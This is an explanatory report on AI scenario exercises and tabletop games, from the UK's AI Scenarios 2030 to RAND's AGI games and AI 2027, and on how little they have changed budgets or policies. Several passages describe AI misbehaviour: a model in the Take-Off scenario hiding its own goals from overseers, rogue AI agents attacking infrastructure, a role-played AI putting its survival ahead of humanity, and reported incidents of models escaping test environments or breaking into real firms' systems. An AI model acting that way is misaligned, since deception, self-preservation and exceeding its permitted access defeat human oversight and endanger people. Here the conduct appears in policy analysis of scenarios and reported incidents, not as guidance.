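# Turning AI Scenarios into Decisions by Labs and Governments

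## What AI scenario exercises are and what counts as changing a decision

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, written to inform choices. It need not be likely. Military planners and oil companies used scenarios for decades before anyone wrote them about advanced AI. Governments, think tanks and AI companies now use them too, because the people who set budgets and write rules must act before they know how fast AI will improve or who will control it. A scenario exercise is any organised use of a scenario, whether that means writing it, testing plans against it or acting it out.

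Organisers of AI scenario exercises nearly always say they aim to improve decisions, but judging whether an exercise changed any decision requires some agreement on what kind of exercise it was, which decision the organisers hoped to affect, and what would count as evidence.

### Three forms of exercise

Governments mostly use sets of contrasting scenarios without probabilities. The scenarios in a set differ in their answers to a few important questions that nobody can yet settle, and readers work out how a policy would fare in each. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* has four scenarios. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, has five, each with two endings. These differ in whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and whether one developer dominates or several compete.

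Another kind of exercise offers a single detailed narrative as a forecast. A forecast states what will happen, or how probable it is, in a way that someone can later score, so the writers commit themselves to dates, quantities and a sequence of events. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, whose stated goal was "predictive accuracy". Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to be right, so a story with five independent details, each 80% likely, has only a 33% chance of getting all five right. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AXRP podcast, Lifland said the team wanted to write the most plausible story it could at that level of detail, and put the particular goals it gave its fictional AI at perhaps 10% or 20% likely.

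Lifland also explained why stringing together the most likely event of each month gives a poor forecast. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any month, the most likely outcome each month is that it doesn't happen, yet the chance of it happening at least once in three years is about 67%. It is therefore fairer to judge such a narrative by its broad shape than by its details. The same format can also be used to give advice. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project team behind *AI 2027*, describes what the team thinks governments should do and states that this is not a prediction.

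In a tabletop exercise, or role-played crisis, participants act as decision-makers and work out how they would respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour design from RAND, the US policy research organisation, in which 10 to 16 players act as the officials who advise the president on national security. An expert briefs them on a crisis and they argue about a response. The scenario then advances, usually for the worse, and they argue again. Note-takers record which judgements the players got stuck on, which capabilities they lacked and which plans they wished already existed. The result is a list of gaps in preparedness. The exercise gives little indication of how likely the crisis is, and it does not really test a policy, since the players improvise theirs.

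The forms mix in practice. The *AI 2027* team, for instance, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises.

### How the UK government built its scenarios

*AI Scenarios 2030* is a good example of the contrasting set. The Government Office for Science, which advises UK ministers on scientific evidence, published it in June 2026. The office worked on the scenarios with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, and the institute's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

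The office developed the method in 2023 for an earlier set of scenarios, with help from more than 70 experts. Its staff chose five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that are both influential and highly uncertain. They gave each factor two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. Removing the incoherent ones left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 set, the office rewrote the evidence and the stories, and separated AI's effect on jobs from the spread of AI use, making six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5.

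| Critical uncertainty (meaning of a 5) | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and model access (many companies and countries compete at the frontier) | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security (AI acts as intended and stays under human control) | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
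| Adoption (businesses and households use AI throughout and give it wide autonomy) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement (AI mainly replaces workers) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation (nations agree on shared governance standards) | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The scores are relative to what the office finds plausible for 2030, so a 1 on capability still means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026.

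Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score but very different consequences. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, organisations keep AI under close control, and defenders mostly keep pace with attackers. In Open Frontier, progress also slows, but models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the best private ones, and attackers pull ahead. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are a similar pair, and in both AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment holds steady, while in Transformation Economy, firms automate on a large scale and most of the profits go abroad. Officials can see from these pairs how much depends on things other than technical progress. In Take-Off, which has no counterpart, the leading systems outperform experts at virtually every cognitive task from 2029, and the most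 advanced one hides goals of its own while running critical systems.

The office deliberately left UK policy out of the scenarios, because a scenario that already contained a British response could not be used to test what such a response would achieve. The rule is hard to keep. In Augmented Growth, the EU and the Five Eyes intelligence allies, including the UK, have agreed safety standards, and that presumably involved some British policy.

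It also declined to estimate likelihoods, on the grounds that more data or calculation cannot resolve uncertainty this deep and that the real 2030 will combine elements of several scenarios. If the five scenarios overlap, their probabilities would not meaningfully sum to 100%. Leaving them out seems right for a baseline that every department is meant to share. But someone setting a budget needs some view of how much weight to give Take-Off, and will rely on an unstated one if nobody writes it down.

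A more practical limit is that the set covers only five of the 15,625 possible combinations of six factors with five possible scores each. The office concedes that it generally assumes more capable AI will bring wider adoption, so the set has no scenario in which AI is very capable but little used. Testing a policy against all five scenarios therefore doesn't show how it would perform in such a world.

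The office recommends three exercises to policy teams. Backcasting starts from a future the team wants and works backwards to the steps needed now. Stress testing checks a proposed policy against all five scenarios to see where it would fail. The third exercise introduces shocks, such as a policy failing, a trend stopping, or something nobody expected. Teams should also ask what they would need to measure to know which future was arriving, and should write narrower versions of the scenarios for their own field.

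### The decisions at stake and four ways to reach them

In government, an exercise might change decisions about budgets, laws, staffing and contingency plans. In an AI company, it might change how the company divides computing power between products and research, whether and when it releases a model, which safeguards it puts around the model, and which research it pursues. A scenario does not settle any of these decisions. A translation method is a procedure for getting from a description of a possible future to a specific decision, such as how much to spend.

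The decision of how much a government should spend on testing AI models can illustrate all four methods. DSIT's research and development plans allotted the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. The money also covers research funding and briefings for policymakers, but a flat £60 million is a convenient plan to work on. The amount spent affects what the tests can find. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the institute cautioned in July that cheaper tests can understate what a model can do.

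Wind-tunnelling means testing one policy or plan against several scenarios to see where it fails. In Slow Burn, £60 million may well be enough. In Open Frontier, developers in many countries publish downloadable models, so an institute set up to examine a few companies' products before release would miss much of the field. In Take-Off, the leading model deceives its overseers, so a modest programme of tests might do harm by reassuring ministers. Analysts can measure such failures as regret, meaning how much worse an option does in a scenario than the best option for that scenario.

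An option portfolio splits the money between actions that are worthwhile in every scenario and small outlays that keep a later choice open. A permanent core of skilled testers would be worthwhile in all five scenarios. A standing contract for extra computing power, or security clearance for outside specialists whom the institute may never call on, would cost little and let it expand quickly. Players in Smith and colleagues' exercises similarly listed "no-regret" responses, which were worth taking no matter who had launched the attack.

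A signpost is an indicator, chosen in advance, that shows which scenario is coming about. For example, the institute could track the gap between a model's results on a cheap test and on an expensive one. If the gap widened with each generation of models, the institute would learn less each year from a flat budget. The signpost has to change early enough to cover the government's lead time, which is the time between deciding on an action and the action taking effect. Recruiting testers, for instance, takes months.

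A trigger-based commitment, or if-then commitment, is a promise to take a stated action if a stated condition arises. The trigger is the value of the signpost at which the action is due. For example, a finance ministry might promise another £30 million within 60 days if the gap between cheap and expensive tests exceeded an agreed size for two models in a row. AI companies make such commitments in their frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that link dangerous capabilities in their most advanced models to safeguards. In these frameworks, the trigger is a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its protections. Governments could use such commitments too. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that officials without agreed thresholds spent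 the simulated crisis debating what they were facing.

The results of one method can be used in another. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) advises officials to use wind-tunnelling to identify the outside events that should prompt a change of policy, and ways to watch for them. The conditions under which a policy fails in wind-tunnelling are therefore candidate signposts. A signpost becomes a commitment when an organisation sets a numerical threshold for it and promises to act if that threshold is reached.

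### A scale for judging influence

Claims that an exercise was influential can mean almost anything, so it helps to grade them. The evidence scale has five steps:

1. Someone cites the exercise.
2. A written plan changes.
3. Money, staff or a binding rule changes.
4. The organisation follows the rule when its condition arises.
5. Outcomes beat a comparison.

Citation is easy to show because a document search will find it. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its 2023 scenarios, and it describes one application of the 2026 set in detail. The Department of Health and Social Care took Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, rewrote them for hospitals and social care, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to refine them. The published account ends with the refined scenarios and includes no plan, budget or post that changed,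 so on this evidence the case is at the first step.

Showing that an exercise changed a plan requires an earlier and a later version, and some reason to attribute the difference to the exercise. Officials often revise plans and seldom record why. Changes to money, staff and binding rules are even harder to attribute, although budgets are public, because more people have to agree and each has their own reasons. If a rule applies only under a rare condition, years may pass before anyone can tell whether the organisation will follow it. Effects on outcomes are hard to show because nobody can know what would have happened without the exercise, and a precaution that works may leave nothing to observe. The steps do not always happen in order, and a minister can, for example, find money without anyone having rewritten a plan.

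Every step above the first also requires asking what would have happened without the exercise, which is hard to establish for the testing budget. On 24 October 2026, four months after the scenarios came out, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, equal to two years of its planned funding. The institute had helped to write the scenarios and the Treasury had sent people to the workshops, so the exercise could have influenced the decision. But Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the pressure on governments to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing in the preceding months. The institute's own July warning about cheap tests is another possible cause. The extra funding would satisfy the third step if the scenarios had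 caused it, but the sequence of dates cannot establish that they did.

*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the Government Office for Science's manual for civil servants, notes that the benefit of an exercise often lies in new ideas, or in bad ideas that people drop, and that proving the cause afterwards "will be hard". A low place on the scale therefore means that nobody has demonstrated influence, and some real influence will go uncounted. To address this, the manual recommends involving decision-makers from the start. That probably makes an exercise more influential, but it also makes the influence harder to isolate, because an official who attended every workshop has no clear earlier view to compare with.

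Comparing teams that ran an exercise with teams that did not would help only a little, because teams that volunteer are likely to be already inclined to act. An easier and better check is to ask officials to write down how much money they would approve just before the exercise, and to ask them again when the real budget is due. RAND's facilitators do something similar when they ask players to reconsider their first responses at the end of a session, but this shows only whether players changed their minds during the game.

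## What AI scenario exercises have changed so far

Organisers of AI scenario exercises can point to very few decisions that changed as a result. Most of the exercises have at best been cited, which is the first step of the evidence scale. The clearest case of an exercise that led to a programme is a US Army event about adopting AI tools, which had little to do with preparing for AI's possible effects on the world.

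The lack of reported decisions resulting from AI scenario exercises is only limited evidence that the exercises failed, because hardly anyone has gone back to participants a year later to ask what they did. It is stronger evidence about public decisions than secret ones. Laws, budgets and new agencies are public, so if an exercise had led directly to one, its organisers would probably have mentioned it. Contingency plans for a national emergency are often secret, so an exercise could have changed several of them without leaving any public trace.

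### RAND's "Day After" games

The largest series is RAND's "Day After AGI" games, which put players in a crisis involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person. In October 2025, RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 700 seats at two hours a session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has since reported hundreds of simulations.

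Viral Uplift is the biggest of the games that RAND has written up in detail. Over ten sessions, 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, while governments and other groups raced to get similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players gave top priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. The rest of their advice depended on their answers to a few open questions, such as whether AI transforms biological threats or only adds to them, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them.

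These are the players' recommendations, and there is no evidence that any agency adopted them. Even if American spending on biological surveillance rose, it would be hard to credit the games, because public health experts were asking for an increase long before them.

RAND ran its Two Moonshots exercise six times. In the scenario, intelligence agencies report that China has started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then a leading American company announces that it has achieved AGI and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players' advice followed from what they feared most. Those who worried mainly about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. Those who worried mainly about safety would have given up some of the American lead to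 reach an understanding with Beijing. Bringing this disagreement into the open is useful, but it leaves a minister with opposite recommendations.

Players agreed that the government needed its own way to check companies' technical claims. They also often favoured more capital investment and looser energy regulation to help American AI companies. Such policies have many other backers, so their adoption would be poor evidence of the game's influence.

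The Robot Insurgency exercise ran four times from spring 2025, with a total of 50 players. It opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents did it and are still spreading. Smith and colleagues found that players' response depended on who was to blame. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and moved to pre-empt China around Taiwan, but they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly against a rogue AI. Players therefore asked for better tools to trace an attack, and for a back channel to Beijing set up in advance.

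Most of the players who gave this advice were analysts, who may learn a lot from such a game but have no departmental plan to rewrite afterwards. RAND classed 17 of the 50 players as current or former government principals or staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one session, only one of the 12 players came from the government group.

Smith and colleagues plan to run more games. Players may then have the tools that earlier players wanted, such as rapid attribution of a cyberattack, so that RAND can see which ones would help. The results would improve RAND's recommendations but would not show whether any agency had acted on them. RAND started the project itself and paid for it from operating income and gifts, so no agency had commissioned the advice or was obliged to respond to it.

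The games could still have had effects that nobody has recorded. RAND invited serving officials from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies, and some of them may have taken ideas back to their offices. Smith and colleagues also expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises, and they designed the games to prepare people for them. If an official handles a real attack better because of a 2025 game, that improvement will not appear in any budget.

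### Senior officials in Europe and Canada

RAND Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, took the same format to Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each session had 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals use a model called FlowGPT to launch large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the company that makes it, so ministers must admit their own mistake to act against the company. Then a rival model appears that is equally capable, has few safeguards and is free for anyone to download, so putting pressure on one company no longer solves the problem.

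Shamir and colleagues report that the officials had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT and had to rely on its developer's account of the risks. They wanted independent technical staff who could evaluate models, and a review of how exposed national infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks. They also suggested using public funding and procurement to get more information out of developers, which a finance or procurement ministry could do without a new law. RAND published these recommendations on 1 July 2026, and five months is too short to expect much from three national governments.

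Germany's experience shows how easily an exercise could get credit it has not earned. In June 2026 the country's National Security Council decided to create an AI Security Institute, which would provide the kind of independent testing that players had asked for. But Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, links the wider attention to the issue to a public debate about the possible use of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, in cyberattacks on the German financial system. The game may have helped persuade some officials who played it, but showing that it did would require minutes of the council's discussions or testimony from the people who prepared them.

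Canada's exercise was even closer to the centre of government. The Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted it in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives spent a day on five scenarios for 2030. In the mildest, AI stalls at its current level. In the next, AI is more advanced and mostly does what its users want, but society as a whole becomes fragile. The other three involve superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities: several controllable systems in competition, a single controllable system, and one that nobody controls.

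Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, conclude that governments must start preparing now for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years. They recommend that the leading AI powers make arms-control agreements, and that governments prevent anyone from building AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. Canada can do neither alone. If the leading powers will not cooperate, the paper suggests that other governments lay the foundations for agreements those powers could join later. Ottawa could put this into a plan.

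It is hard to tell how much of this came from the participants. They received the scenarios beforehand in a background paper, and the main messages draw on published literature as well as the day's discussion. Participants could comment on a draft but did not necessarily agree with the final version. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call the findings preliminary and hope that more detailed planning will follow. The workshop would reach the second step of the scale if it had changed a Canadian plan, and the Privy Council Office is well placed to say whether it has.

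### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is older than RAND's AGI games. Its designers started with a free-form role-playing game in 2018 and gave it fixed rules the following year at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Players act as governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu, that all want to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024.

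In these games, companies generally race each other, and they stress safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Theft of models or the secrets behind them is one of the most common events. Players tend to form national blocs, and a losing bloc often uses military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Government policy is slow and mostly reactive. Outcomes the facilitators consider good almost always require rivals to coordinate, and deception is common even after players sign an agreement.

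The rules explain some of this, because players were likely to race in a game about a race between four or more competitors. The difficulty of cooperation is more informative, because players were free to cooperate and usually failed unless a government stepped in. But that finding depends on how well people can imitate leaders they have never met. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other.

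The evidence for all these patterns is the judgement of the three lead facilitators, whom an independent specialist questioned using a structured method. The game's best-documented effect is on the facilitators' own views. After running it for almost four years, they worried more that a race for AI could lead to war. They were also more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states.

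There was much less evidence about the players. The team had evaluated the game's effect on participants, but in 2024 it still described the results as forthcoming. Such an evaluation could measure what players learned, but it would not reach the second step of the scale unless it also followed them back to work. The facilitators concluded that changing how companies and governments develop AI takes more than information or lobbying, and a game mostly provides information.

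### Scenario sets from CFG and the UK government

A team at the think tank CFG wrote its five scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025, with several rounds of feedback from outside experts but no players. The team started with 25 factors that could alter important decisions, such as where billions in AI investment go, and narrowed them to nine. Treating each factor as a yes-or-no question gives 512 combinations. The team threw out those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest by similarity. The team's main message for policymakers is that no future resembles business as usual, because even wide adoption of existing AI would change work and institutions.

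CFG published its five scenarios so that policymakers could test their policies against them. In a follow-up, it proposed policies meant to be worthwhile whichever AI future arrives, such as hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay and creating special zones for computing infrastructure. Officials can do more with this list than with the scenarios alone, but it is still a list of proposals. Eight months after finishing the scenarios, CFG and RAND Europe concluded that EU and national strategies did not yet match the potential stakes (*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, RAND Europe, December 2025).

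The easiest citations to find come from other scenario writers. CFG says that the UK government's use of a similar method for its 2030 scenarios confirmed CFG's own choice. It also sought feedback from the *AI 2027* team and joined a study group of scenario researchers. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite both CFG and *AI 2027* as examples of the approach. All of this counts as the first step on the scale, but it shows that scenario writers read one another, which is far from affecting policy.

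The Government Office for Science says departments across government have used its 2023 scenarios. This claim is more relevant because departments make policy, but "used" could mean anything from an afternoon workshop to a rewritten strategy. Departmental papers and ministers' answers to parliamentary questions are the obvious places to look for a named policy that changed. Even there, a mention would only be another citation unless the text credited the scenarios with a particular choice.

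### The attention that AI 2027 received

Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), which also reports that the scenario attracted attention among AI researchers and in the media. In a 2025 interview, Vance said he did not know whether the United States could pause AI development if the technology became dangerous, because China might not pause too. Some readers took this as a success because a vice president was discussing a pause at all. Others thought it a failure because Vance saw the story as one about competition with China. He made no commitment, and Axios reports no decision that followed from his reading.

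It would be unfair to hold this against the scenario's writers, who said they were not recommending or urging anything. They hoped to start a broad conversation, and they did. But being widely read is not the same as changing decisions, and it often depends on luck. *Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's decline through underinvestment in AI, came out on 11 June 2026. Caudron's critical response, *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, notes that Washington cut off European access to Anthropic's latest models the next day, and that within days the scenario was one of the most discussed papers of the year.

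The team's tabletop games are smaller and more intense. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, described one with about a dozen players, including a US president, a chief of staff and one person who represented the whole AI safety community. Adler played the AI, which became more capable with each 30-minute round, representing a few months. A dice roll at the start determined the AI's values, and Adler's character had to put its own survival ahead of humanity's interests. The game aimed to help players understand rapid AI development and handle it better if it happens. Adler came away with a sense of what a misaligned AI might try, but this is one player's account of what he learned, and no decision at a lab or in government has been traced to these games.

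The team's *AI 2040* plan, published in July 2026, proposes an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040, including a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Axios quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's writers, defending the value of making good recommendations even if "your audience is probably not going to listen". Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace of AI development so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the idea.

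Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, says that real incidents fuelled the executives' call to slow down, although the dates alone might suggest that the scenario prompted it. AI models had escaped their testing environments at several companies, and a Google model had got into the systems of three real firms during a cybersecurity test. Years of scenarios about escaping AI may have made the executives quicker to see what such incidents meant, but nobody has shown this. Their call is also still some way short of a changed plan.

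The predictions in AI 2027 have held up fairly well. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, with more data, they had raised the estimate to about 75%, which means a year of events in the scenario takes 16 months in reality. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. However, they were grading their own work, and the result depends on how they combine the predictions. A simple average over individual predictions already gave 75% in February, though they considered that a worse measure.

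The team's forecasts have also moved closer to the original story. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median estimate had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the team's estimates had again moved slightly earlier.

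Most other forecasters made the opposite mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly all had been too slow. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. A government that had planned around *AI 2027* would have prepared a few months too early, which is probably less harmful than preparing too late. So it is hard to blame the quality of the forecast for the lack of decisions traceable to it.

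### The US Army's exercise and Project ARIA

In September 2025, Secretary of the Army Dan Driscoll hosted an AI tabletop exercise for about 15 chief executives. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), that exercise launched Project ARIA, a programme to bring AI into the Army quickly. Its three parts are getting AI models to front-line units, automating the paperwork of planning and budgeting, and using AI to manage supply chains.

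The Army held a second exercise on 27 April 2026, this time with 14 senior cybersecurity executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the scenario, an adversary in a future Indo-Pacific crisis uses AI to attack Army networks faster than human defenders can respond. The Army asked the executives which existing tools could help, and planned to pilot promising ones within 30 to 90 days. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who commands the Army's cyber forces, left with 19 points to consider.

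Project ARIA puts the first exercise on at least the second step of the evidence scale. It would reach the third if the project brought new money or staff, but the Army mentions neither in its account, which comes from its own public affairs office. Driscoll may also have planned the project before inviting anyone, in which case the exercise was mainly a way to bring companies on board. Even so, he had the authority to start a programme, and the people who could supply the tools were in the room.

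## Why exercises leave budgets and policies as they were

There is little evidence that scenario exercises in older fields changed many more decisions than the AI ones have. But the older exercises are more useful for learning why exercises often leave decisions unchanged, because people have studied them afterward. Researchers have compared experts' opinions before and after a scenario workshop, a planner at Shell has described how his first scenarios failed, and a British public inquiry has traced what officials did with the 22 lessons of a pandemic exercise.

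Some exercises don't change what decision-makers believe. After others, officials accept the lessons but don't act on them, usually for mundane reasons such as having no money or nobody responsible for the work. Writers on scenario planning have mostly focused on beliefs, but in government the failure to act on accepted lessons may matter more.

### What evaluations have found

*Looking back on looking forward* (2009), written for the European Environment Agency by Robert Lempert of RAND and three colleagues at RAND Europe, reviewed 52 works that evaluate scenario planning. It found little compelling evidence for the large claims that advocates often make. It identified only one empirical study of whether organisations that use scenarios perform better. In that study, British water companies and IT consultancies that used scenarios tended to have higher profits and returns on capital, but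 this may only mean that successful firms can spend more time on planning. The review found no study that had gone back to organisations years later to check whether scenarios had led them to strategies that held up better.

The effects they did find were mostly indirect. Scenario exercises made people more aware of a problem and led them to question the assumptions behind a policy, and these benefits came more from taking part than from reading the published result. Volkery and Ribeiro also wrote an article on scenarios in public policy that year. *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis* (Frith and Tapinos, 2020) lists the outcomes named in that article: stimulating debate, winning stakeholders' support, triggering cultural change, framing the agenda, generating options and appraising them. An exercise could achieve all six without changing any plans, because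 none of them requires anyone to choose an option.

Later research has not settled the matter. Gökmen (2022), in *Scenario Planning Effectiveness, Creativity and the Shipping Industry*, reviewed the evidence again and found support for several of the benefits practitioners hope for, but also some undesirable effects on users. He concluded that scenario planning may not suit everyone or every situation.

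Frith and Tapinos think part of the trouble is that practitioners explain at length how to run a scenario exercise and assert that it works, but rarely show how any particular step produces a particular result. Frith and Tapinos borrow an example from research on crime prevention. A security camera in a car park may reduce theft because thieves fear being caught, or because it reminds drivers to lock their cars, and whether either happens depends on the place. An equivalent explanation of a scenario workshop would state which part of the workshop changes which belief, in whom, and under what conditions.

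Even a complete explanation of that sort would not cover changes to budgets. Frith and Tapinos set out to explain changes in how managers think. They consider only managers who attend a workshop, whereas most ministers will encounter a scenario by reading a report of the workshop.

### An experiment with transport experts

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, tested working professionals, whereas the only earlier experiments they could find on managerial judgement had used students. They held workshops at an American state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency, all of which had real choices to make about infrastructure for the next 30 years. The agencies picked company owners, transport executives, government planners and others for their knowledge.

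A few days before the experiment at the state department and the port, each expert stated whether the agency should make each of about 15 investments and how sure they were. Each then received one scenario to read. On the day, groups of 10 to 15 people discussed their scenario. Each person then divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful each would be in that scenario, vetoed one to three as wasteful, and answered the original questions again. After lunch, everyone saw all the scenarios, compared the groups' verdicts and answered the questions a third time.

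Between the first and last questionnaires, the experts changed 55% of their 343 judgements at the state department and 70% of their 285 at the port, where a finer scale made small changes easier to register. Their average confidence barely changed, although advocates often recommend scenarios as a cure for overconfidence. At the port, it was 81.1% before and 81.4% after.

The changes partly followed the scenarios. By midday at the port, the experts had changed 288 of 404 judgements. When their group had found an investment useful, 63% of the changes favoured it, compared with 47% of all changes. When the group had found it wasteful, 69% of the changes went against it, compared with 53% of all changes. Only about 20 more judgements moved in the direction of the scenario than the averages would suggest. The workshops had no control group, so some of the other changes may have come from people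 answering the same question differently on a different day.

Experts were least likely to change the judgements they had started out completely certain about. At the port they changed 37% of these, compared with 71% of judgements overall. This is partly because an answer at the top of a scale can only move down, but it is still discouraging, since the people who control budgets have often held firm views about them for years.

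The federal agency's workshop is the most relevant to budgets. Its 27 experts recommended how to invest in each of 13 types of infrastructure, choosing from options that ranged from building specific projects to setting aside a general fund for that type. After they worked through several scenarios, the share of recommendations for specific projects fell from 65% to 50%. The share for the general fund, the most flexible option, rose from 7% to 11%, and the share for the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%. Scenarios therefore seem to make people more willing to keep their options open, though half of the recommendations were still for the least flexible one. The 351 pairs of before-and-after answers are also weaker evidence than 351 independent pairs would be, because they came from only 27 people.

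Phadnis and colleagues measured recommendations made by people who were not accountable for the results. An official who wants a flexible fund, by contrast, has to defend it to a finance ministry that would prefer a list of projects. No one knows how long the shift in opinion lasts once participants go back to their normal work.

### Shell and its managers' assumptions

Shell's scenarios of the early 1970s are the best-known success in the field, but they began with a failure. Pierre Wack, who ran the business environment division of Shell's planning department from 1971 to 1981, described them in *Scenarios* (1985). Previously, Shell had planned with a system that looked six years ahead and in effect assumed that existing trends would continue.

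The first global set from Wack's team had four scenarios. One continued existing trends. In the second, oil-producing governments tripled their tax take and growth slowed. In the third, the economy grew at half its expected rate, and in the fourth, demand moved from oil to coal and nuclear power. The set was consistent and covered a wide range, but top managers could do nothing with it. Wack wrote that many companies reach this stage, hear managers ask "So what! What do I do with scenarios?", and give up on scenarios, often because the planners decide that managers can't cope with uncertainty.

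He did not accept that explanation. The same managers regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploring for oil that might not be there. For those decisions they had geological theory and comparisons with similar sites. The scenarios listed uncertainties but gave the managers no way to judge them.

The team therefore studied what each group of producers, consumers and companies wanted. They expected Iran's reserves to grow for about five years and then shrink, as production overtook new discoveries. Iran would then have good reason to stop expanding production and push for higher prices. A manager who assumed that supply would keep up with demand now had to explain why Iran would act against its own interests. Wack concluded that scenarios help only when they change decision-makers' assumptions about how the world works, and that this takes much more effort than writing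 good scenarios.

The magazine's introduction to his article credits the scenarios with preparing Shell's management for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. It also describes Shell selling its excess oil in 1981, before prices collapsed, while other companies were stockpiling.

Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning* notes that scholars dispute whether scenario planning caused Shell's success, and Wack's own account gives grounds for doubt. Before Shell adopted scenarios, its studies of the long-term oil market had already predicted a switch to a sellers' market and abrupt changes in price. The central insight may therefore have come more from ordinary analysis than from scenarios. Wack was also describing his own work, more than a decade later, and nobody can know what Shell would have done in 1973 with the earlier studies alone. He would presumably have answered that managers can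 read a prediction of scarcity and still plan as if oil will be plentiful.

### Changed minds as a result in themselves

Defenders of scenario planning object that judging it by the decisions that follow misses its purpose. Harvard Business Review (2013) argues that Shell's scenarios were never really about predicting the future, and Arie de Geus, a former head of planning at Shell, described their aim as "changing minds, not making plans". Someone who comes to see the world differently may make dozens of later choices differently, and nobody will trace them back to a workshop.

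*Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that fits this view. In 2005 the new director of NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a 20-year strategy. A team from outside the centre's leadership wrote three scenarios, including one in which the centre became an "integrator" that linked NASA with commercial and foreign partners. At a retreat in 2006 the leaders rejected the scenarios, partly because many of them thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, and wrote their own. The exercise would have looked like a failure at the end of the retreat, but the centre later formed alliances with industry, created the post of chief technologist and adopted some of the scenarios' vocabulary.

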